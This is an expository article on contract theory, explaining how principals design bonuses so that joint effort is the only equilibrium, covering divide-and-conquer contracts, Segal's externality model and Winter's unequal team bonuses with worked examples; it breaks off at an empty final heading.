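# Designing incentives so that the intended coordination outcome is the only equilibrium

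## One equilibrium among several, or the only one

Unique implementation means designing rewards so that a group of agents has exactly one equilibrium, the outcome the designer wants. It is part of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to influence what others do. The designer, whom economists call the principal, may be a firm with employees, a government that subsidises investment, or a person or program that assigns work to several AI agents. A contract is the principal's commitment, made before the agents act, to pay each of them an amount that depends on something the principal can verify afterwards.

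The difficulty arises when one agent's effort is worthwhile only if others also make an effort. In *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture at Boston University, Halac (2024) describes a coordination problem as one in which agents need to act consistently but cannot be sure what the others will do. Examples include teamwork, joint investment, bank runs, and the sale of goods that become more useful as more people own them.

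Economists usually predict what agents will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent would gain by changing only its own action. A game can have several equilibria, so a contract may make joint effort an equilibrium but leave a second one in which nobody makes an effort. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which of the two the agents will play.

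### A project with two tasks

The following small example is used throughout. Two identical agents have one task each, and the project succeeds only if they complete both. An agent who works bears a cost of 1 and completes the task for certain. An agent who shirks bears no cost and completes it with probability 1/2. The project thus succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one works and 1/4 if neither does. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) uses this technology for any number of agents. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) works through the two-agent case with a general cost and a general probability that a shirker completes the task.

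The principal faces two restrictions. Because of hidden action, she sees whether the project succeeds but not who worked, so she cannot pay for effort directly. Because of limited liability, payments cannot be negative, so she cannot fine the agents when the project fails. Paying them after a failure would weaken their incentive to work, so she promises each agent a bonus if the project succeeds and nothing otherwise.

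An agent that expects its colleague to work gets b − 1 from working and b/2 on average from shirking, where b is its bonus. Working is at least as good when b − 1 ≥ b/2, that is, when b is at least 2. Offering each agent a bonus of 2 therefore makes joint work an equilibrium. The project then succeeds for certain, so the principal pays 4, the least that can sustain this equilibrium. The agents' payoffs under this contract, with agent A's first, are as follows.

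| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **A shirks** | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The lower right-hand cell is also an equilibrium. If B shirks, A gets 1/2 on average from shirking. Working would raise the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2, giving A an expected bonus of 1, which is equal to the cost of effort, so A would net 0. A therefore shirks if B does, and B shirks if A does for the same reason.

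Both agents and the principal are worse off under joint shirking than under joint work. If success is worth 12 to the principal, joint work leaves her with 12 − 4 = 8. Under joint shirking she gets that 8 only one time in four, an average of 2. If she had offered no bonuses, the agents would still have shirked, but she would have kept an average of 3, so the contract is worse for her than no contract when coordination fails.

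A modest raise does not eliminate the joint-shirking equilibrium either. At a bonus of 3 each, an agent whose colleague shirks gets 3/4 from shirking and 1/2 from working. Joint shirking remains an equilibrium at every common bonus up to 4, which is twice the bonus needed to make joint work an equilibrium.

The gap between 2 and 4 arises because an agent's work adds 1/2 to the chance of success if the colleague works and only 1/4 if the colleague shirks. Actions like these, where an agent gains more from acting when more of the others act, are called strategic complements. With strategic substitutes, an agent gains less when more of the others act, as when several people search for the same lost object.

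A second equilibrium can arise even when the principal observes what agents do. Halac gives an example in which the principal can see who joins a venture and can pay for joining. Joining costs an agent 1 if the other joins too and 2 if it joins alone. If the principal pays each agent 1 for joining, there is an equilibrium in which both join, but there is also one in which both stay out, because a lone joiner would incur a cost of 2 and receive 1. If the costs are reversed, so that joining costs 2 when the other joins and 1 alone, the actions are substitutes rather than complements. A payment of slightly more than 2 then persuades an agent to join even if the other does, and is more than enough if the other stays out. Each agent therefore joins whatever it expects the other to do, and the principal eliminates the bad equilibrium without paying extra. The extra cost of eliminating it arises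 with complements, whereas Halac concludes that with substitutes a concern for the worst case "has no bite".

### What a guarantee requires

Rewards achieve partial implementation if the intended outcome is an equilibrium under them, possibly one of several, and unique implementation if it is the only equilibrium. In the example, partial implementation costs 4.

A principal usually wants the intended equilibrium to be the only one because she wants a guarantee that the work gets done. An extra equilibrium would do her no harm if nobody played it. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2025), an article with the same title as the lecture, starts from a principal who wants the highest payoff she can be sure of across all equilibria. When the agents' efforts are complements, guaranteeing that everybody works is equivalent to making that outcome the only equilibrium.

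Each agent's effort makes work more attractive to the others. If everybody starts out shirking and agents switch to working whenever they prefer it, nobody who switches has a reason to switch back, and the process stops at an equilibrium. Everyone who works in this equilibrium also works in every other one, because an agent who wants to work alongside a few others also wants to work alongside more. This makes it the lowest-effort equilibrium, and the worst case. Joint work is the only equilibrium exactly when everybody works even in this one. With two bonuses of 2, the process never starts, because neither agent wants to be the first to work.

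Halac and colleagues also note that, in their team problem, a contract that makes joint work the only equilibrium makes it the only rationalizable outcome, meaning the only one left once agents discard every action that no reasonable belief about the others could justify. Joint work then follows if each agent is rational, believes the others are rational, and so on, even without the matching expectations that Nash equilibrium assumes.

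At a bonus of exactly 2, an agent who is sure its colleague will work is indifferent between working and shirking. To make working strictly better, the principal must pay more than 2, but there is no smallest number above 2, so there is no cheapest contract. The literature handles this with a convention, which Halac states as a condition on the whole scheme. Rewards count as uniquely implementing an outcome if that outcome is the only equilibrium once the principal raises every payment by any positive amount, however small. A bonus quoted as 2 then means slightly more than 2. Two bonuses of 2 still fail this condition, because joint shirking remains an equilibrium when each bonus is 2.01.

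### Trusting the agents to coordinate

Much of economics does not require the intended equilibrium to be unique. The principal proposes a contract together with the equilibrium she would like, and the analysis assumes that the agents play it. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) lets the principal select her favourite Nash equilibrium, even though she is cautious in every other respect. She does not know all the actions open to her agents, and she judges each contract by the worst that those unknown actions could do to her.

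His defence of a weaker assumption rests on communication. When their pay is linked, agents have a reason to discuss what they will do, even if they cannot make binding agreements. It is then implausible that they would settle on an equilibrium when another would make them all better off. Joint shirking in the example is an equilibrium of this implausible kind, because it gives each agent 1/2 while joint work gives each agent 1. If the argument holds, the principal needs to pay only 4. Winter's work is the main source of the finding that the best contract may pay identical agents unequally. But Kambhampati reports Winter's concession that some optimal contract treats them alike if agents always play an equilibrium that they could not all improve on.

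Some authors insist on uniqueness for convenience rather than out of distrust. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (2020), a mathematical study of firms with several layers of managers, accepts that a manager might reasonably choose whichever of his agents' equilibria he likes best, but considers only contracts with a single equilibrium to keep the problem manageable.

Other papers do not allow the principal to coordinate agents on her preferred equilibrium. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, makes this restriction an explicit part of the problem and examines what changes as a result. Winter defines a satisfactory scheme as one in which all agents make the effort in every equilibrium. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, extends this requirement to a setting where the principal has no contract with one of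 the parties whose behaviour matters.

There is also a position between the camps. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan studies problems in which a single function of everyone's actions changes in proportion to an agent's gain whenever that agent changes its own action, with a weight for each agent. One moderate prediction is that agents play the equilibrium at which this function is highest. Chan finds a contract that is optimal under every selection rule more pessimistic than that one. A principal facing such a problem can therefore have good reason to choose this contract without always expecting the worst equilibrium.

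The example gives some reason to doubt that talk can be relied on. Even if A plans to shirk, A wants B to work, because B's effort raises A's expected bonus from 1/2 to 1. So A has a motive to promise effort whether or not A intends any, and B, who knows this, learns little from the promise. Talk is more reliable when it leads both agents to see that joint work is good for them and that neither has a reason to back out, but the second condition barely holds under the cheapest contract.

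If an agent thinks its colleague will work with probability q, working adds (1 + q)/4 to the chance of success, so the agent works only if the bonus is at least 4/(1 + q). At q = 1 this is the familiar 2. At q = 0.9 it is about 2.11, and at q = 1/2 about 2.67. A principal who pays exactly 2 therefore gets effort only from agents who are certain that their colleague will work. Allowing for some doubt adds little to the bonus in a team of two, but it adds more as the team grows. In a project with ten tasks, a bonus of 2 each still makes joint work an equilibrium, but if every agent puts an independent 5% chance on each of the nine others shirking, the necessary bonus rises to about 2.5.

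Precedent can take the place of communication. A team that has worked well together for years has reason to expect that to continue, without needing a contract to create the expectation. A focal point, an outcome that everyone sees as the obvious one, can create the same expectation among people who have never met. An instruction from a respected manager or a published target can make an outcome focal. Precedent and focal points are free, and where they are strong the case for paying more than 4 is weak. But precedent can also lead a team with a record of shirking to expect more shirking. A new team has no precedent, and a single bad project may be enough to reverse expectations.

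In some settings, agents have little opportunity to agree on an equilibrium. Halac's lecture includes a seller whose product is worth more to each buyer the more others buy it. In one version, a buyer's valuation is a personal taste, spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplied by the share of the population that buys. A seller who could pick the equilibrium would charge everyone about 0.22 and sell to two thirds of them. But at that price, or any other positive price charged to everyone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody buys, because a product without users is worth nothing. The buyers are strangers and have no meeting at which to agree to buy. Kambhampati's argument is also limited because it rules out only equilibria that are bad for all the agents. If the agents prefer the outcome that the principal wants to prevent, she is worse off the more freely they talk.

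The extra cost of uniqueness is the lowest total payment for unique implementation minus the lowest for partial implementation, which is 4 in the example. The principal can guarantee uniqueness by offering each agent slightly more than 4, so that each works whatever the other does. The total is then about 8, so the extra cost is at most 4. Contracts that rank the agents and pay them unequally can cost less, but they have drawbacks other than money. Yuan describes a trilemma between low cost, fairness and transparency. In Yuan's account, existing contracts that rule out coordination failure in every equilibrium either pay a great deal and treat identical workers differently, or keep each worker's terms private. A firm that must publish its pay scales cannot keep terms private, and a public body may have no authority to pay two people differently for the same job. When the payments are training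 rewards for AI agents, it is not obvious what the designer gives up by raising them.

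## 1991 to 2003: divide-and-conquer contracts

The method of removing unwanted equilibria by treating agents unequally grew out of a dispute about exclusive dealing, in which a buyer promises a seller not to buy from its rivals. American judges had concluded in some cases that monopolists used such promises to keep competitors out. From the 1950s, Aaron Director, Edward Levi and others of the Chicago School of economics replied that a monopolist could not profit this way. A buyer who signs gives up the lower price that competition would bring, and will want compensation for it. But the seller cannot afford this compensation, because a monopoly price also deters purchases that were worth making and so costs buyers more than it earns the seller.

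This reasoning is sound if a single buyer's refusal is enough to bring a competitor in. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a competitor that cannot produce cheaply without a minimum number of customers. If there are 100 customers and the competitor needs 15, the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86, because only 14 remain. A buyer who expects 86 others to sign expects to pay the monopoly price either way, so it loses nothing by signing. A buyer who expects nobody else to sign would lose the competitive price by signing, so it refuses. It is therefore an equilibrium for every buyer to sign and also for every buyer to refuse, although all of them prefer the equilibrium in which everyone refuses.

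In another of their examples, the monopolist needs 90 of 100 buyers to sign. Each buyer loses 14 by paying the monopoly price, and the monopolist earns 10 from each. If the buyers all expect one another to sign, the monopolist pays them nothing and earns 1,000, while they lose 1,400 between them. If it cannot rely on this, it can offer 90 buyers slightly more than 14 each. Those 90 sign whatever they think the others will do. The remaining ten can see that the competitor will stay out, so they sign for next to nothing. The only equilibrium is now for everyone to sign, but the monopolist spends 1,260 to earn 1,000.

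The result is different if each buyer loses 11 instead of 14. Paying 90 buyers and leaving the other ten unpaid then costs 990, which gives the monopolist a profit of 10. It could not make a profit by offering everyone the same terms, because any common offer below 11 leaves an equilibrium in which every buyer refuses, and paying 11 to all 100 buyers would cost 1,100.

A monopolist can do better by approaching the buyers one at a time, with every decision public. Suppose each buyer's loss is again 14 and the monopolist has already paid 70 buyers in full, at a cost of 980. It needs 20 more signatures. Paying for them would cost 280, and success would bring in 300 from the 30 buyers who have not yet signed, so the monopolist would be willing to pay. The next ten buyers know that if they refuse, the monopolist will pay the last 20 and the competitor will stay out anyway, so they sign without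 payment. The same reasoning applies to the buyers who follow. The monopolist has spent 980 to earn 1,000, whereas simultaneous offers would have lost it money.

Rasmusen and colleagues also made a more doubtful claim about simultaneous offers. They argued that if the monopolist could profitably pay 90 buyers in full, it would not need to pay anybody, because every buyer would know that the monopolist could guarantee success and would expect it to succeed. But a buyer considering an offer of zero knows that no better offer will come. If it expects the others to refuse, it should refuse too. To be sure of the outcome, the monopolist therefore has to actually make the payments.

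Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston reworked the analysis in a comment published in 2000. In a reply, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them for improving it and said the comment confirmed their two main conclusions: that excluding a rival by contract is normally too expensive for a firm, and that under certain limited conditions exclusion can be profitable, effective and bad for society.

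### Segal's model

Segal credited his work with Whinston with prompting a general theory. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies one principal who deals with N agents. She offers each agent a contract that specifies an amount of trade and a payment. The agents see all the offers and accept or reject them simultaneously. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ(x) − tᵢ, where x is the list of all the agents' trades and tᵢ is what agent i pays the principal, which is negative if the principal pays the agent.

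The agents affect one another because uᵢ depends on the whole list, not just on agent i's own trade. Economists call these effects externalities. A "trade" in this model can be, for example, signing an exclusive contract, selling a share to a corporate raider, forgiving part of a firm's debt, or promising an employer not to join a union.

In this model, the principal can observe each agent's trade, unlike a principal whose agents choose their effort in private. The contracts are also bilateral, so the payment to one agent cannot depend on what another agent does. Chan notes that without this restriction, in most such models, the principal could easily create a unique equilibrium and keep all the gains for herself.

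In his 1999 article, Segal assumed that the agents play the equilibrium the principal likes best. He acknowledged in a footnote that there may be several equilibria and that the agents may prefer a different one. His 2003 article uses the same model, and Chan describes the two articles as the model's most optimistic and most pessimistic versions. In the 2003 article, Segal examines two prohibitions on the principal, one against coordinating the agents on her preferred equilibrium and one against offering different contracts to different agents.

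These prohibitions are independent. The monopolist who pays 90 buyers and leaves ten unpaid can discriminate but cannot choose the equilibrium. A monopolist who must offer everyone the same terms may still be able to rely on the buyers to expect one another to sign, and can then offer them all nothing. A ban on discrimination costs the monopolist money only if it also has to worry that all the buyers will refuse.

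### The cheapest way to remove the other equilibria

Halac presents a simpler version in which each agent chooses whether to act, and the principal pays those who do. One can picture her abstract two-agent example as a joint venture in which joining costs an agent 2 if the other stays out and 1 if both join. If the principal pays each agent 1 for joining, or 2 in total, both joining is an equilibrium, but so is both staying out.

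To eliminate that equilibrium, the principal must pay at least one agent 2, enough to make it willing to join alone. The other agent can infer that the first will join, so it expects a cost of 1, and the principal must pay it at least that much. The minimum total is therefore 3, and making the equilibrium unique costs the principal an extra 1.

The agent who receives 2 gets all of this extra payment. It needed 2 to be willing to join alone, but because its colleague also joins, its cost is only 1 and it keeps a surplus of 1. Its colleague does the same thing at the same cost and gains nothing. Splitting the total of 3 equally would not work, because neither agent would join alone for 1.5, so both staying out would still be an equilibrium. This is true even at slightly more than 1.5 each, which is enough to make joining the risk-dominant action, meaning the best choice for an agent who thinks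 its colleague is equally likely to join or stay out.

The same approach works with any number of agents. Let cᵢ(S) be agent i's cost of acting when S is the set of other agents who act, defined as its payoff from not acting minus its payoff from acting, before any payment from the principal. Actions are strategic complements if cᵢ(S) never rises when more agents join S. A ranking scheme puts the agents in an order and pays each exactly its cost of acting when only the agents before it act.

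Halac states in a lemma that when actions are complements, every ranking scheme makes joint action the only equilibrium, if each payment is taken to be slightly higher than stated. The lemma also states that any other scheme that achieves this costs at least as much as some ranking scheme.

A ranking scheme makes joint action the only equilibrium once every payment is raised slightly. The first agent in the order then receives more than its cost of acting alone. With complements, that is the highest cost it can face, so it acts whatever the others do. The second agent can therefore count on the first to act. Its payment exceeds its cost of acting alongside the first, and others acting as well can't raise that cost, so it acts too. The same argument applies to each remaining agent in turn. Such a game is dominance-solvable, meaning that only one outcome is left after repeatedly deleting actions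 that are worse whatever the remaining actions of others. Every equilibrium survives these deletions, so there can be no equilibrium other than joint action.

The proof that no scheme can be cheaper works in reverse, deriving an order of agents from the payments. Suppose a scheme makes joint action the only equilibrium once the principal raises all payments slightly. With these higher payments, universal inaction is not an equilibrium, so at least one agent would gain by acting alone. That agent goes first in the order. The outcome in which only that agent acts is not an equilibrium either, so some agent would gain by changing its action. It cannot be the first agent, who prefers acting alone to universal inaction, so it must be one of the others, who goes second.

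The same step then repeats. Agents already in the order have at least as many others acting as when they joined. Because actions are complements, their costs have not risen, so none of them wants to stop. The agent who gains by changing its action must therefore be one who is not yet acting, and the process cannot end until all N agents are in the order.

In the resulting order, each agent's payment plus the small increase is more than its cost of acting with the agents before it. The order may depend on the size of the increase, but N agents have only finitely many possible orders, so some order works for arbitrarily small increases. In that order, each agent's original payment is at least its cost of acting with those before it. The ranking scheme for the same order pays exactly this cost, so its total is no higher than the original scheme's. A principal looking for the cheapest scheme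 therefore needs to consider only ranking schemes.

The first half of the proof uses complements to show that an agent willing to act alongside those before it in the order is still willing when those after it act too. The second half uses them to show that no agent leaves the order once in it.

If the N agents are identical, their order doesn't affect the total. Let c(k) be an agent's cost of acting when k others act. The cheapest contract that makes joint action an equilibrium pays everyone c(N − 1), for a total of N × c(N − 1). The cheapest contract that makes it the only equilibrium costs c(0) + c(1) + … + c(N − 1). If joint action must be the only equilibrium and the principal must pay everyone the same amount, each agent has to get c(0), because nobody would be willing to start for less, and the total is N × c(0). The table gives these totals for Halac's two agents and for a team of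 ten whose cost of acting falls in equal steps from 2 for a lone agent to 1 when everyone acts.

| | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action is an equilibrium | 2 | 10 |
| Joint action is the only equilibrium, unequal payments | 3 | 15 |
| Joint action is the only equilibrium, equal payments | 4 | 20 |

In both cases, unequal payments halve the extra cost of uniqueness. Halac shows that even when agents are identical in skill and effort, the cheapest scheme always pays strictly more to those earlier in the order. The principal can choose that order by drawing lots. When the agents differ, some orders cost more than others, so she has to work out whom to put first.

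The first agent in the order can decide without considering the others, but the last of ten has to know what the principal has offered the other nine and be confident that each of them will follow the reasoning down the order. The offers therefore have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if each agent sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about what the others have received.

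The scheme also wastes money if the principal's worry was unfounded. If both agents would have joined for 1 each, she pays 3 in total when 2 would have been enough. Chan argues more generally that contracts designed for the worst case are likely to forgo large profits in better cases, while agents are likely to reject contracts designed for the best case when conditions are worse.

### Why substitutes cause no difficulty

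When agents' actions are strategic substitutes, the principal gets uniqueness at no extra cost, because a payment that covers an agent's cost when everybody else acts is more than enough when some do not. A principal who wants all the agents to act also pays identical agents the same amount.

A ranking scheme would fail here. Suppose joining costs an agent 1 if it joins alone and 2 if both join. The scheme would pay agent A 1, its cost of joining alone, and agent B 2, its cost of joining after A. But once B joins, A's cost rises to 2 and A does better to leave, so both joining is not an equilibrium. The principal has to pay each agent 2, a total of 4.

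Whether actions are complements or substitutes can depend on who the principal is. In Segal's 1999 takeover example, a shareholder who sells to a raider gives up what the share would have been worth if kept. If the raider would improve the firm, that value rises as more shareholders sell. Each shareholder then wants to hold on while others sell, so sales are substitutes. If the raider would damage the firm or strip its assets, the value falls as others sell. Shareholders are then more willing to sell if they expect others to, so sales are complements. Divide-and-conquer offers therefore help the harmful raider but not the beneficial one.

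### Efficiency and bans on unequal offers

A contract that is good for the principal may be bad for the parties as a group. The 1999 article explains when this happens if she can choose the equilibrium. She offers each agent just enough to make it indifferent between accepting and rejecting when all the others accept. Her profit is then the total surplus of all the parties minus the sum of what each agent would get by being the only one to refuse. She therefore gains both from increasing the total surplus and from making refusal less attractive.

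If an agent who refuses is unaffected by what the others do, the principal cannot reduce this sum, and Segal shows that she chooses an efficient outcome. If the others' trades harm an agent who refuses, the principal has a motive to trade too much, because more trade makes refusal worse. Exclusive dealing is an example, because a buyer who refuses to sign loses the chance of a competitive price when enough others sign. If the others' trades benefit an agent who refuses, the principal has a motive to trade too little.

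Segal proves these conclusions for the case in which total surplus depends only on the total amount of trade and all agents trade in the same units. Almost all the applications he discusses satisfy both conditions. He also gives a two-agent counterexample in which total surplus depends on how trade is divided between the agents. An agent who refuses benefits from the other's trade, yet the principal trades more in total than is efficient, because cutting her trade with one agent makes it worthwhile to increase her trade with the other by more than the cut.

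In the 2003 article, Segal finds that both prohibitions reduce total trade if agents are more eager to trade when others trade more. If agents are less eager when others trade more, the prohibitions have little or no effect. He also finds that both typically reduce inefficiency.

Invented numbers for the takeover example show how less trade can be an improvement. Two shareholders each own one share, worth 10 if neither sells. A harmful raider wants both shares. If one shareholder sells, the value of the other's share falls to 6. The takeover is efficient only if the firm is worth more than 20 to the raider, because the shareholders give up shares worth 20 in total.

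- A raider who can rely on each shareholder to expect the other to sell pays 6 for each share. She goes ahead whenever the firm is worth more than 12 to her.
- If she cannot rely on this but can make unequal offers, she pays 10 for one share and 6 for the other, so she needs the firm to be worth more than 16.
- If she must also make equal offers, she pays 10 for each share and goes ahead only if the firm is worth more than 20 to her. With both prohibitions in place, the takeover happens exactly when it is efficient.

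If a beneficial raider would instead raise the value of a remaining share to 14, she has to pay 14 for each share under all three sets of rules. She gives up on efficient takeovers in which the firm is worth between 20 and 28 to her, and the prohibitions do not change this.

Segal's finding holds typically, not always, and the joint venture can be an exception. An agent who stays out gets nothing and loses nothing, whatever the other does, so actions are complements only because agents who join lower each other's cost of joining. Joint participation costs the agents 2 in total, so it is efficient if it is worth more than 2 to the principal. Suppose it is worth 3.5 to her and she gains nothing if only one agent joins. With unequal payments she spends 3 and the venture goes ahead. If the law requires equal payments and she insists on a guarantee, she would have to spend 4, so she abandons the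 venture and a surplus of 1.5 is lost. A ban on unequal offers protects shareholders from a harmful raider, but here it leaves the principal and one of the agents worse off.

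## 2004: unequal bonuses for identical team members

In Segal's model, the principal can pay agents for acting because she observes their actions. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (*American Economic Review*, 2004) studies the harder case in which actions are hidden and she can reward agents only for the joint project's success. Winter wanted to explain why organisations have hierarchies even where nobody has authority over anybody else, and why top managers of the same firm receive very different bonuses.

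### The bonus at each rank

Let p(k) be the probability of success when k agents work, and let c be the cost of effort. An agent that expects exactly k − 1 colleagues to work gets p(k) × b − c on average from working and p(k − 1) × b from shirking, where b is its bonus. It is indifferent between the two when

b = c / (p(k) − p(k − 1)).

The bonus is thus the cost of effort divided by the amount that the agent's effort adds to the chance of success. The principal ranks the agents and offers this bonus to the agent ranked k. The argument for ranking schemes also applies here, because at any given bonus an agent gains more from working when more colleagues work.

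In the project with two tasks, the first agent's effort raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2, so its bonus is 4. The second agent's effort raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, so its bonus is 2. The total is 6, compared with 4 for partial implementation, so uniqueness costs an extra 2. After deducting the cost of effort, the first agent keeps 3 and the second keeps 1, although they are identical and do the same work.

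The principal pays this much because she can see only whether the whole project succeeds. If she could see effort, she could pay each agent 1 for working, and both would work whatever they expected of each other. If she could see which tasks were complete, she could pay each agent 2 for completing its own. Working would then earn an agent 2 for certain and shirking would earn it 1 on average, whatever its colleague did. Joint work would be the only equilibrium, at a total of 4. In this example, uniqueness costs extra only when the bonus depends on the whole project, because an agent's reward for effort then depends on what its colleague does.

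*Anonymous Contracts* (2026) examines a setting where the principal does see whether each agent succeeds. The best contract still pays agents unequally if their costs differ. For example, if working costs one agent 0.1 and another 0.01, and each succeeds half the time when working, the contract pays them 0.2 and 0.02 for a success. It would pay identical agents the same. The paper's less discriminatory alternative pays every successful agent the same amount, which can vary with the number of successes.

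But the second equilibrium can remain even when the principal has more detailed information. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), the principal has a signal about each agent. The cheapest contract that makes joint effort an equilibrium rewards an agent only if its signal matches those of both neighbours, but joint shirking can also be an equilibrium under that contract. The robust alternative arranges the agents in a chain and, for each agent not at an end, ignores one neighbour's signal. It costs more because it uses less of the available information.

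### Larger teams

With N tasks, the project is certain to succeed if everybody works, and each shirker halves the chance of success. If the cost of effort is 1, the last agent in the order needs a bonus of 2, the one before it 4, the one before that 8, and so on, up to 2^N for the first agent. The total is 2^(N+1) − 2. The totals below are calculated from Winter's formula.

| Number of agents | Joint work is an equilibrium | Joint work is the only equilibrium, unequal bonuses | Joint work is the only equilibrium, equal bonuses |
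|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

In a team of ten, the first agent's bonus is 1,024, which is about half of the total bonuses and 512 times the last agent's bonus. The project needs all ten tasks to succeed, so if the other nine agents shirk, the first agent's effort raises the chance of success only from 1/1,024 to 1/512. The bonus must be large enough to make effort worthwhile for that small increase, even though the project is certain to succeed when the whole team works.

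Uniqueness adds much less to the cost if shirkers usually complete their tasks anyway. If a shirker succeeds with probability 0.9, each bonus is only about 11% higher than the next one down the order. Every bonus is at least 10 under both partial and unique implementation, because effort now makes less difference. Ten agents then cost 100 under partial implementation and about 168 under unique implementation, so uniqueness adds about two thirds to the cost instead of multiplying it a hundredfold.

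Winter also considers giving all the tasks to a single agent who bears the same cost for each. That agent compares working on everything with working on nothing, so for ten tasks it needs a bonus of 10/(1 − 1/1,024), just over 10. Nearly all of the 2,046 in team bonuses therefore comes from dividing the same work among agents who decide separately. An employer has a strong reason to combine the tasks if one agent can do them all.

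No ordinary employer pays one of ten identical colleagues 512 times as much as another. The calculation is more useful as evidence against using this contract for a large, fragile project than as a prediction of what members of such teams earn.

### Changing how the work fits together

Hatakeyama (2025), in a paper whose main title is also *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the firm choose its technology as well as its bonuses. In his example, two consultants, Alice and Bob, must produce an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed share of the less complete task.

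If Alice does the analysis and Bob the report, the project succeeds if both work and fails otherwise. A consultant who expects the other to shirk cannot improve the chance of success, so no bonus for success can eliminate joint shirking. If each instead does half the analysis and half the report, the chance of success is 1 when both work, 1/2 when one works and 0 when neither does. Each consultant's effort then adds 1/2 to the chance of success whatever the other does. If effort costs each consultant 1, bonuses of 2 each make joint work the only equilibrium.

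Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose among a wide range of technologies would always pay identical agents equally. With the cheapest technology, each of the n agents, in some order, adds 1/n to the chance of success, and the firm pays each of them n × c. The total of the bonuses depends on the reciprocals of the agents' contributions, so reducing one contribution below 1/n raises the total by more than increasing another by the same amount lowers it.

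For ten agents with a cost of 1, each bonus is 10 and the total is 100. This is far below 2,046, and uniqueness costs nothing extra. But it is five times the 20 that a principal would pay under the original technology if she could trust the agents to coordinate. A firm that trusts its team may therefore prefer work in which any single failure is very damaging, because each agent's effort then matters greatly when the others work. If it needs a guarantee, it does better with work in which an agent can make progress alone. Hatakeyama notes that a firm might plausibly have only a narrow choice of technologies, or find particular ones costly to choose, and places this scenario between Winter's case and his own.

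### When identical agents should get different bonuses

A technology has increasing returns to scale if each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Winter proves that the cheapest bonus scheme that makes the intended outcome the only equilibrium gives every worker a different bonus if and only if returns are increasing.

Under the formula, the required bonus falls at every step if contributions rise at every step, so no two agents get the same amount. If two successive contributions are equal, those two agents can get the same bonus. For example, if the first of three agents adds 0.2 to the chance of success and the next two add 0.4 each, a cost of 1 gives bonuses of 5, 2.5 and 2.5.

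Equal bonuses are optimal when the last agent to join adds no more than any earlier one, as with strategic substitutes. For everyone to work, each agent needs a bonus of c divided by the last agent's contribution. Under this condition, that bonus is enough to make an agent work however many others do.

*Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production* (Winter, 2024) gives an example with three agents. The chance of success is 0 if nobody works, 1/3 if one agent works, 1/2 if two work and 7/12 if all three do. The first agent to work therefore adds 1/3, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Getting all three to work requires a bonus of 12c for each. An agent who expected to work alone would need only 3c, so these bonuses also rule out every other equilibrium. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008) likewise conclude that equal treatment of identical agents is optimal when their contributions are substitutes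 or independent.

The theorem thus predicts wider pay gaps in a team whose work is complementary, where one member's failure ruins the project, than in a team whose members contribute independently, even if the members of both teams are equally able.

### Small differences between agents

The order is arbitrary when agents are identical, but a very small difference between them can determine it. Winter considers three agents with costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, who each complete their task half the time when they shirk. The unique optimal scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The agent with the lowest cost gets the highest bonus because the formula multiplies the three costs by 8, 4 and 2, and the principal pays least in total when the largest multiplier applies to the lowest cost.

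The same thing happens if the agents have equal costs but their tasks differ slightly in importance. If shirkers complete the three tasks with probabilities 0.5, 0.5001 and 0.5002, the bonuses are 7.995, 3.999 and 2.001. Someone who saw only the pay would probably conclude that the first agent was far more valuable than the third. Halac and colleagues describe these payments as discontinuous because a slight change in the agents can cause a large change in what they earn.

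The theory gives the principal a strong reason to keep the gaps between the bonuses, but hardly any reason to care which agent gets which bonus. With Winter's three costs, the optimal order requires a total of 14.00008 and the reverse order 14.0002, a difference of 0.00012. Any consideration outside the model, such as seniority or the cost of measuring the agents so precisely, could outweigh that difference.

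### Agents who see each other's effort

In Winter's *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006), agents act one after another instead of all at once, and respond to the effort of those before them. The principal again sees only whether the project succeeds. When an agent shirks, the project loses more than that agent's contribution, because later agents react to the shirking.

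Suppose that in the two-task project agent A moves first and B sees what A does. With a bonus of slightly more than 2, B works if A has worked and shirks if A has shirked. A therefore chooses between joint work, which succeeds for certain, and joint shirking, which succeeds with probability 1/4. Working thus raises the chance of success by 3/4, so A needs a bonus of only 4/3. The two bonuses total about 3.33, which is less than both the 6 needed for unique implementation when the agents decide simultaneously and the 4 needed for partial implementation.

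The saving is much larger in a team of ten. Each agent knows that if it shirks, everyone after it will too, so the first agent needs a bonus of only 1/(1 − 1/1,024), or about 1.001. The bonuses rise along the line to 2 for the last agent, who has no one left to influence, and they add up to about 11.6.

The agents who move later therefore get the higher bonuses. Winter finds that, for the same reason, agents with lower costs should move later. Tasks that are more likely to fail when an agent shirks should also come later, when fewer colleagues can observe the effort. When returns are decreasing, as in his three-agent example, the order of moves and what the agents know about one another do not affect their rewards.

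Winter also asks whether a principal could save money by accepting a lower chance of success. When shirkers nearly always complete their tasks, she can reduce the total promised bonuses by motivating only some agents to work and promising the others nothing. She cannot reduce the total when shirkers rarely complete their tasks, because leaving some agents to shirk makes the rest harder to motivate.

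Sequential work is a cheap solution, but it requires that the tasks can be done one after another and that agents can observe effort the principal cannot. Halac and colleagues point out that agents often can't observe each other's effort either, and that they can't respond to it when tasks must be done in parallel.

### Equal pay for unequal agents

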